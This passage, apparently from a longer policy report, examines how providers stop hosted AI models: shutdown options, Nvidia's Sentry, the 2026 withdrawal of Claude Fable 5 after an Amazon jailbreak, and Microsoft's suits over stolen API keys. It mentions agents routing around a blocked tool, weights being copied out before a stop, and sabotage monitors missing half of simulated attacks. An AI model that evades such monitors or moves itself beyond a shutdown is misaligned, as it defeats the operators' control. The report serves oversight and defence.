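A provider with the right to act must still choose what to switch off. It can cancel one customer's access key, cut the power to a whole building, or do something in between. Narrower actions spare more bystanders but require the provider to know more. The table lists these actions roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Action | Hosting arrangement | Who can do it | What stops at once | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
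|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Developer's own service; managed model service | The company running the service; the customer, for its own keys | New requests that use the key | Other keys, and sometimes temporary logins made with the revoked one | Issue a new key |
| Limit the request rate | Developer's own service; managed model service | The company running the service; the customer, for its own users | Requests above the limit | Requests below the limit | Raise the limit |
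| Disable one capability | Any, if the agent's tools have controls outside the model | Whoever controls the tool or the agent's permissions | Use of that tool | The model and its other tools | Restore the permission |
| Suspend an account | Any service with accounts, including rented GPUs | The company that holds the account | The account's requests and logins; rented machines only if the provider stops them too | Other accounts; stored files | Reopen the account and restart its machines |
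| Withdraw one model | Developer's own service; managed model service | The developer; the cloud company, on its own service | Everyone's requests to that model there | The same model on other services | Offer the model again |
| Stop machines | Rented GPUs, including those a developer rents | The customer; the cloud company | Every program on those machines | Stored files; automatic replacements | Restart, if the hardware is still free |
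| Isolate a network | Rented GPUs; colocation | The customer; the cloud company or building's owner | Contact with the outside | Programs already on the machines | Reopen the connections |
| Shut a facility | Colocation; a cloud company's own data centre | Whoever operates the building | Every machine inside | Copies in other buildings | Restore power, then restart systems in order |

### Keys, request rates and tools

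An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account to bill. If a criminal has stolen a key, revoking it shuts out both the criminal and the victim's software until the victim installs a new one. Many cloud systems let the holder of a key create temporary credentials, which can stay valid for hours after the key is revoked. An intruder who created some in advance keeps access until they expire or someone cancels them.

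Revocation is more precise when every AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) has its own credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises Bedrock customers to give each agent an identity, so that they can revoke one agent's access and leave the others working. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, recommends credentials that expire, which would eventually stop even an agent that everyone had forgotten. In December 2026, AWS announced a product that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). These measures mostly help honest customers control their own agents, since a customer who built an agent to attack hospitals would have no reason to make it easy to revoke.

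A rate limit suits a provider that suspects misuse but is not sure. It slows attacks that need many attempts, such as sending hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt, while an honest customer's service slows down but keeps running. Rate limits are little use when a single answer could do serious harm.

Disabling one capability means taking away a tool, such as web access or the ability to run code, while the model keeps answering questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI building not security for AI buildings* describes AgentCore Policy, an AWS feature that lets customers start by denying an agent everything and then allow particular tools. NVIDIA says its OpenShell software can change an agent's permissions while the agent is running. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that also works on the resources an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble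 to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Disabling one of an agent's tools can lead it to act in unintended ways. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports Nvidia's warning that agents can stray from their tasks when an action is blocked. For instance, an agent that can no longer send email might write a program to send it. Whoever disables the tool should therefore watch the agent afterward and be ready to stop it completely.

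### Accounts, models and machines

On a managed model service, the cloud company can suspend an account simply by refusing the customer's requests. On rented GPUs, the provider must both lock the customer out and stop the machines, because a model that is already running doesn't need its owner to log in. Google takes both steps when it suspends a project.

Withdrawing a model from everyone makes sense when the fault lies in the model, for example when a newly discovered jailbreak works for any user. AWS showed it could do this when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 from Bedrock in June 2026. Customers who did nothing harmful also lose access, and the model may remain available from its developer or another cloud company. A company that only rents out GPUs ordinarily can't withdraw a model.

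Stopping machines ends every program on them, but large services use software that automatically replaces failed machines. If a provider stops ten machines one at a time, that software may start ten more. The provider has to disable the software first or suspend the whole account.

The power to stop rented machines stays with the companies that operate them, not the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia's *No backdoors no kill switches no spyware* argues that a kill switch built into a GPU would create a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. Nvidia's tracking software for data-centre GPUs has no kill switch either, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but the security objection is reasonable, since anyone who stole control of such a switch could turn off hospitals' computers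 as well as criminals'.

Isolating a network can be less disruptive than stopping machines, even though it may affect more of them, because the model stays in memory. The model can't reach a victim's computers or receive instructions from its owner while the network is isolated. Some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections, so the provider may have to break existing ones separately. The provider also has to keep a protected way into the network for itself.

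Shutting down a data centre is a crude way to stop one model, and it may not work. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails, so somebody must switch those off too. Large cloud services also run in several buildings and can move traffic between them automatically. A shutdown makes most sense in a colocation data centre where the dangerous system fills the building and the tenant refuses to act.

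None of these actions reaches every copy of a model on every company's machines. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security firm Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. IT Brew also asked whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should make the decision within a single company. A cloud company and its customers could agree in advance who may order each action and whom to call at night.

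### What survives a stop

Stopping a model removes it from a machine's working memory, but its weights normally remain in storage. The customer can load them again as soon as the account reopens. Backups may hold more copies, and so may the customer's accounts at data centres in other parts of the world. The provider can search for the customer's other accounts, but it can't delete a copy moved to a rival's servers or a disk at home.

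A customer can copy a model's weights quickly. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about two minutes. A warning that allows a day to respond therefore gives a dishonest customer plenty of time to move the model elsewhere. If the model is open-weight, the customer can download it again.

An agent may also have started things that no longer depend on it. Suppose an agent has broken into a hospital's network and installed a program that will encrypt patients' records at midnight. Stopping the agent before then will not stop the program, because it runs on the hospital's own computers. Nor will it undo emails the agent has sent, passwords it has given to other people, or a second agent it has started on another company's servers. Somebody has to find these and warn the people affected,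 which is one reason not to delete the agent's data in a hurry.

### Preserving logs and machine state

A provider that immediately wipes a harmful system could destroy the best evidence of whom the system harmed and where else it is running. Logs may show which outside computers it contacted. The machine's memory may hold the system's current instructions, the passwords it has collected and the programs it has started, but most of this disappears when the power goes off.

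If the provider can reliably isolate the machine, it should usually do that first, then copy the memory and disks, and only then stop the machine. If it can't, it has to stop the attack before saving the evidence. The saved copy may include the dangerous model, so the provider needs to store it offline and limit who can open it.

An honest customer may be able to use this material to show that an intruder controlled its account, and the provider may then restore the service sooner. The police may need it to connect an account to a person. The developer needs it to determine whether the model behaved unexpectedly or did what the customer asked.

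On managed services, prompts that could help an investigation may be close to deletion when it begins, so the provider has to place a hold on them immediately. If the service keeps no prompts, as with Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, any record of them has to come from the customer.

On rented machines, the provider may be unable to read the data it saves. Rediff's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Unveils Vision For AI Agentic Era* (2026) reports that Garman said in December that AWS servers have "zero operator access", meaning that even Amazon's staff can't reach customers' data on them. This is Amazon's own description, and it can't cover everything AWS holds, since AWS employees may read flagged Claude Fable traffic on Bedrock. AWS might be able to preserve an encrypted disk from such a server but need the customer's help to open it, and confidential computing makes reading saved data even harder.

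### The cost of delay

Suppose a hosted chatbot answers 500 requests a second and the provider learns that some of its answers are helping criminals. The chatbot will answer another 600,000 requests if the provider takes 20 minutes to stop it, or 5.4 million if the provider takes three hours. If one request in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer, that means 60 harmful answers in 20 minutes or 540 in three hours.

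If the provider limited the chatbot to five requests a second while its staff investigated, only 6,000 requests would get through in 20 minutes, and perhaps one would produce a harmful answer. But 99% of legitimate requests would also fail, so it would be better to slow only the suspected accounts. An agent carrying out an attack, however, may do its worst damage in far fewer requests, and can still complete the attack when slowed.

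AWS, Microsoft and Google do not appear to publish how long suspension takes after an alert or complaint. The time limits in Google's documents apply to customers' corrections and appeals. A useful figure would separate the time taken to notice the harm, confirm it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Revoking a key or blocking a connection is usually quick, so most of a long delay probably comes before that step.

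Automatic systems can shorten the wait, but they can only stop what they detect. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a person. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour in tests with 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, 20 of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses, only some of which had since been patched. These tests concerned Anthropic's monitoring for sabotage by its own model, so a cloud company's results could differ. The tests are still a good reason not to rely on automatic detection alone.

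### Garman's case for isolation first

Garman thinks the debate gives too much attention to emergency shutdown. *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026), a Reuters report, covers the essay he published on 23 November 2026. Garman thinks engineers should build systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". The host would then not have to trust the model, because the surrounding system would limit the damage.

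TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) describes an essay whose main analogy is a car, in which drivers rely on the ordinary brakes and steering and keep the emergency brake as a last resort. The essay also compares an AI model to water outside a house. Water has no intention of entering the basement, but it will find any crack in the foundation, and a model pursuing an objective will likewise go through a gap in its boundaries. TechRadar connects the essay to worries about the attack on Hugging Face and a breach of the software-hosting site GitHub by the open-weight model Kimi K3.

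Garman advises giving an agent no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. He also wants developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he accepted that responsible development might include halting production of new models, even while competitors release theirs without proper testing.

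Garman is right that prevention is better than a fast shutdown. An agent that never had the password to a payroll system can't empty it in the minutes before somebody notices. He also has a commercial interest in this view, since AWS launched several products for controlling agents at its annual conference the following week.

Limiting an agent's permissions works best when an honest company runs an agent that might misbehave. A criminal who rents GPUs chooses the agent's permissions and will grant whatever the attack requires. AWS can still isolate that customer from other customers, but most customers need some internet access, and an attack can use the same access. Suspending the deployment may then be the only way the provider can stop the attack.

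### Nvidia's Sentry

Nvidia launched Sentry, a watchdog for AI agents, in September 2026. It enforces limits of the kind Garman recommends, but from hardware that the agent can't reach. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a processor that handles a machine's network traffic and is separate from the chip that runs the agent. NVIDIA (2026) says that the agent can get answers from its model only through this processor.

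Sentry decrypts each request and compares it with rules about which models, tools and data the agent may use. It also inspects the memory around the agent to check that the approved software is running. Specialised AI models can look for changes in the agent's behaviour. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block the request or quarantine the agent. It keeps tamper-evident records on the separate processor, which could help investigators if the agent had altered the logs on its own machine.

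Nvidia claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. At 500 requests a second, a ten-millisecond delay would let through about five requests. But the claim covers only the time after Sentry has recognised a violation, and no independent test of it appears to be public. If the rules permit a harmful action and the behaviour looks normal, a fast quarantine doesn't help. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes Sentry's reliability as an open question that depends on how operators configure it and how well it detects bad behaviour.

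Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net, not a universal off switch. Sentry needs supported hardware, so it won't protect the many machines that lack a BlueField-4. Microsoft and SpaceXAI support Nvidia's wider safety initiative, but that doesn't mean either has installed Sentry across its data centres. A provider that installed it would be reading its customers' agent traffic, which raises the same privacy objections as inspecting rented machines.

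Sentry stops agents only when they break its rules, so its effectiveness depends largely on who writes those rules. A bank could use Sentry to contain its own agents, and a cloud company could require it for customers who want to run powerful ones. But if the cloud company let each customer set the rules, a criminal could permit every action, and Sentry would not intervene.

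## The removal of Claude Fable 5 from cloud platforms in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, on 9 June 2026, and AWS, Google and Microsoft began selling it the same day. Three days later it was no longer available on any of their services, because the US government had ordered Anthropic to prevent foreigners from accessing it. The case shows how a model can be removed from several clouds at once when its developer agrees to remove it.

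Anthropic had built two products on the same model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers sent requests that looked like hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws before criminals discover them.

### From Amazon's test to the export order

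Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent that day. Jassy also said that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him.

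Other reports suggest the warning was less accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

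Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Both models were still online at 2:30 p.m., when that deadline would have run out.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls. Anthropic now needed government approval to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter and nine hours after the call.

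### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for them too. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The ban therefore covered a French engineer in Seattle as well as one in Paris, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

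An account's payment card and internet addresses give a rough idea of where somebody is, but they don't distinguish a French engineer in Seattle from an American colleague in the same office. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one API key may serve a whole company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the ban could also apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to the model on a foreign employee's behalf.

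Anthropic was one step further removed from people using Fable through Bedrock, Foundry and Google's platform, because only their employers had their passport details. To keep Fable running for Americans alone, Anthropic would have needed thousands of firms to check their employees' citizenship and block non-Americans on a Friday evening.

Anthropic might have kept a few American organisations connected if they could vouch for their users. The government approved a similar arrangement for Mythos 5 two weeks later, after long negotiations. On the night of the removal, a mistake could have brought criminal penalties, so cutting off everyone was the safe choice for Anthropic, though expensive for its customers.

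### What each cloud company did

AWS gave the clearest public account. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern Time, it posted a status notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" and that all other models, including Opus 4.8, would keep working. Anthropic had to ask because AWS runs Claude on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. The notice doesn't give the time of the request, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the four hours after Lutnick's letter AWS needed to revoke access.

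Microsoft's clearest notice came from its subsidiary GitHub. In an editor's note dated 12 June, GitHub (2026) told users of its Copilot coding assistant that it had suspended Fable 5 everywhere in the product, following Anthropic's announcement. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available. Microsoft never added a similar note to Foundry's launch post for Fable. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so it may have switched the model off there without much help from Microsoft. Microsoft kept promoting its other Claude models during the dispute and made them generally available in Foundry on 29 June, while Fable was still offline, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports.

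Google said the least publicly about the removal. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable's arrival on 9 June, but the entries for the following two weeks cover other products and don't mention its removal. Google may have told customers privately or on a status page. Anthropic later named Google Cloud, along with AWS and Foundry, among the places where it still had to restore access, which shows that Google did lose the model.

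Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that programs requesting Fable by name after its removal received a "404" error, the standard code for something a server can't find, and advised developers to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. Claude Marketplaces, a directory of Claude add-ons, reported that new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8. An agent in the middle of a long job would presumably have hit an error at its next request, unless its owner had named a substitute in advance. Microsoft had advertised Fable for programming work lasting days, so some customers probably lost work in progress. Neither AWS nor GitHub explained in its notice what would happen to such jobs.

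In GitHub Copilot, the switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 meant going from Anthropic's 30-day data retention to none. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. If that is right, somebody hunting for those flaws on 13 June could have continued with Opus 4.8, with fewer records kept of their activity.

Security teams complained most. On 14 June more than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director asking them to lift the ban. In the letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

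### Whether the jailbreak justified the order

Anthropic and the White House disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and about how Anthropic responded to it.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic called the technique narrow. The company wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already public. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic added that if recalling models over narrow jailbreaks became a general standard, nearly all new releases would stop, because every company's safeguards have similar gaps.

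Anthropic later tested Amazon's examples on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable, could write the one piece of exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

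The White House's case rests more on Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Nolan reports that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

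These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei seems to have argued that the finding was too minor to need a withdrawal, and officials who thought it was dangerous could reasonably have taken that as a refusal. On the technical question, the public evidence supports Anthropic, since a jailbreak that only gets Fable to produce what Haiku produces without one adds little danger. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and Moussouris received the report from Anthropic too.

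Anthropic produced a fix within three weeks, so the government's request for one was feasible. But the ninety-minute deadline gave Anthropic enough time to switch the model off and hardly enough to build and test a new safeguard, so in practice the company could only withdraw the model.

Officials also distrusted Anthropic before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the company had added about 50 organisations to the list of those with access to Mythos after the government approved an earlier list, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion.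 Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", but no court reviewed it because Anthropic complied at once.

### How access returned

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first talks ended two days later without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. There were about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards thus returned before the public one, which makes sense if the worry was about who had access. Mythos had few enough users for officials to approve them as a group, while Fable had been released to the general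 public.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to its own apps and API on 1 July, about 18 days after removing it. Anthropic promised to bring Fable back to the three clouds as quickly as possible. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable would return to Bedrock the next day, and said AWS's own testers had helped strengthen the model's safeguards.

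Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of Vercel, which resells access to many models, that only the safety classifiers had changed, not the model. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

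Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards so that officials can test both before release, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have prevented the two sides' day-long argument over whether the problem was serious.

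None of this solved the problem that had forced Anthropic to cut off everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Anthropic may have changed nothing, since Fable went back on sale around the world. If the government reissued the order, Anthropic would probably have to shut the model down for all customers again.

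### Amazon's part in the case

Amazon hosted Fable, was one of its sellers, and raised the warning about it. It had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the model's removal. That it still reported the jailbreak suggests that cloud companies will not always keep quiet about a partner's product. Its motives remain unclear. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon stayed out of the negotiations that followed. One of its engineers said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

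AWS's terms let it suspend a service immediately over a security risk to third parties, but Amazon did not use this power to stop Fable. It kept selling the model on Bedrock after its researchers found the jailbreak, and revoked access only when Anthropic asked. Amazon may have thought the flaw was too small to justify a withdrawal, or that the decision belonged to Anthropic. The episode is weak evidence of how well Bedrock's abuse monitoring catches customers who misuse a model, because Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing Fable themselves.

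### If Anthropic had refused

Everyone who had to act on 12 June was willing to. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and asked AWS to do the same. The cloud providers lost one model but kept selling the other Claude models, and no company had to shut down a customer's machines.

Removing Fable would have been much harder if Anthropic had been unwilling to cooperate. AWS could still have removed it from Bedrock, but most people used Fable through Anthropic's own apps and API. To cut off that access, the companies that rent servers to Anthropic would have had to either guess which servers ran Fable or shut off all of them, and shutting off all of them would have taken down Opus 4.8 and every other Claude model. Anthropic could also have moved Fable to whichever host was slowest to act.

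Anthropic and the government spent most of Friday arguing about whether to remove the model, and a developer determined to keep it running could have prolonged the dispute for days. Anthropic knew of no attack that had resulted from the jailbreak, so Friday's delay seems to have done little harm.

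## Lawsuits and seizures against people who abuse hosted AI services

A cloud company can suspend its customers' accounts, but some people who misuse hosted models have no account to suspend. They use keys stolen from paying customers and never agreed to the provider's terms. Replacing a stolen key shuts them out only until they steal another, so a provider that wants to stop them for longer has to go to court or to the police. Microsoft, for example, sued members of Storm-2139, a network that sold illicit access to OpenAI's models on Azure.

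### The case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images on Azure OpenAI, the service through which it then sold OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a network stole keys from several customers, including firms in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to make thousands of harmful images. Some were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network also used up credit that the customers had paid for.

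Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network's members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Microsoft could replace only its own customers' keys, but the network also targeted other companies' services. Microsoft alleges that one member adapted a tool to Google's cloud, apparently with stolen Google keys, and teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock as further targets.

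Microsoft sued on seven grounds, none of which depends on a law about AI. The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Two more come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools to do so. Microsoft argues that its Azure software, including its content filters, is such a work. It also makes a trademark claim, because the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source, and a claim under RICO, a law written to fight organised crime. The last two grounds, under Virginia law, are trespass on Microsoft's computers and interference with its customers' contracts.

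Under the copyright act, Microsoft can ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing access controls. It alleges at least 2,500 acts, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Collecting the money from defendants in several countries would be difficult.

### From a replaced key to a court judgment

Replacing the stolen keys was the quickest step and the only one that directly stopped the misuse. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the network's access when it discovered the misuse. But Microsoft also says the fraud lasted from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, nearly eight weeks. Both could be true if the network had many keys and each one worked until Microsoft found it. Microsoft expected the attacks to resume if the network obtained more keys.

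Gathering evidence took much longer, and Microsoft did not file its complaint until 19 December, almost five months after the discovery. Azure OpenAI stored prompts for up to 30 days at the time, so Microsoft would have had to save the relevant ones long before it sued. It also had to connect the defendants to Virginia, where it wanted to sue, so it pointed out that the companies managing ".org" and ".net" web addresses are based there and that the network saved its images to an AWS computer in the state.

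Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings these cases, usually pursues only the most serious or persistent offenders, according to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*. Its staff consider whether a suitable law exists, a court has jurisdiction, the company is willing to name people publicly, and the result would justify the work.

Microsoft filed the complaint under seal, which kept it secret from the defendants. A defendant who knew about the case could move a website or delete evidence before a court order took effect. The court issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can grant after hearing only one side. It later granted a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends.

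The restraining order let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own servers, where investigators could study it. The court also let Microsoft demand information from others earlier than usual and preserve evidence where the network's systems were hosted. The seizure cut the sellers off from some buyers, but it could not delete tools people had already downloaded.

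After the case became public on 10 January 2025, some members of the network began blaming one another. One person told Microsoft's lawyers that the defendants sold nothing and that others ran "the real enterprise", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. Such tips may help investigators, but the senders have an obvious reason to mislead them. Other members posted the lawyers' personal details online.

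On 27 February, ten weeks after its first complaint, Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason, it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, while keeping the right to bring them again. Naming people can deter others and makes it harder for the accused to start again under the same alias. Only the authorities can arrest them, and Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

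No judgment appears to be public. Law360's case-tracking page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, shows none. Microsoft's list of its actions, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentions the seizure but no arrests. The allegations against the four people remain unproven.

The table compares the case with two of Microsoft's other lawsuits. Storm-1152 was a Vietnamese group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Amadey and StealC are malicious programs that relied on the same infrastructure. The dates for that case come from Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026).

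| Stage | Storm-1152 | Storm-2139 | Amadey-StealC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft notices the abuse | By February 2023 | Late July 2024 | No date given |
| Microsoft files its complaint | December 2023 | 19 December 2024 | 10 June 2026 |
| Court grants a restraining order | December 2023 | By 10 January 2025 | 11 June 2026 |
| Case becomes public | The week after the order | 10 January 2025 | 24 June 2026 |
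| Latest known result | Default judgment, 29 August 2024 | Preliminary injunction | Preliminary injunction, 7 July 2026 |

A court can therefore act within a day of receiving a complaint, and most of the delay comes from the investigation beforehand. A final judgment takes longer. Microsoft brought an earlier case in the same Virginia court in 2019, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted a permanent injunction in April 2021 after the defendants failed to respond. Such default judgments are common when defendants are anonymous or live abroad.

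### How much the action against Storm-1152 achieved

Storm-1152 created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale, and its buyers included groups involved in ransomware and extortion. It also sold ways to pass the tests websites use to keep out automated programs. In March 2023, one large Microsoft customer had such serious problems with fake accounts that it blocked all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses.

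Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023. It said sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%, which closely matched the share of sign-ups (60% or more) that Microsoft or its partners had later identified as abusive and suspended.

Suppose Microsoft had been receiving 100 sign-ups a minute, 60 of them abusive. If the seizure stopped all the abusive ones, total sign-ups would fall by 60%. But Microsoft's later list of its actions describes the result as a fall of about 60% in *fraudulent* sign-ups. That would leave 24 abusive sign-ups and 40 honest ones, a fall of only 36% in the total. The two descriptions can't both be right if about 60% of sign-ups were abusive. The first, a 60% fall in total sign-ups, is more detailed and implies a much greater success.

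Either way, the figure is good evidence that the seizure interrupted a large automated operation. Only Microsoft has the underlying numbers, and it gives no dates for the measurement, so the figure does not show how long the fall lasted. It also doesn't show whether the group's buyers found another seller or kept using accounts they already had, or whether ransomware attacks became less common.

The group recovered, at least partly. It opened a new website, RockCAPTCHA, in violation of the court's injunction, according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented Microsoft. Microsoft returned to court on 23 July 2024, about seven months after the first seizure, and obtained another injunction by the end of the month. One of Microsoft's lawyers said the group's activity had dropped to "almost zero for quite some time" after the first lawsuit, which is consistent with a long interruption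 followed by a return.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York tried to make another return by the defendants harder. Its *Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* required two hosting companies, Vultr and Cloud South, and the network company Cloudflare to keep their services to the defendants suspended. It also required them to take all reasonable steps to stop the defendants from getting around the order, for instance by renting another internet address. The court relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts order outsiders to help carry out their decisions.

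Such an order can legally require one cloud company to act on another's complaint. This would be useful against a network like Storm-2139, which could move its tools between hosts. But the order binds only the companies it names, and they still have to recognise a defendant who returns under a false identity.

Microsoft has published no figures comparing the periods before and after it acted against Storm-2139. An anonymous email to its lawyers claimed that one of the network's services had more than 3,500 users and that its operators might have stolen millions from Azure. The writer was accusing particular people, and Microsoft did not confirm the numbers. There appears to be no public evidence that the network returned, but its former users could have bought stolen access from someone else without Microsoft disclosing it.

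### Similar actions in 2025 and 2026

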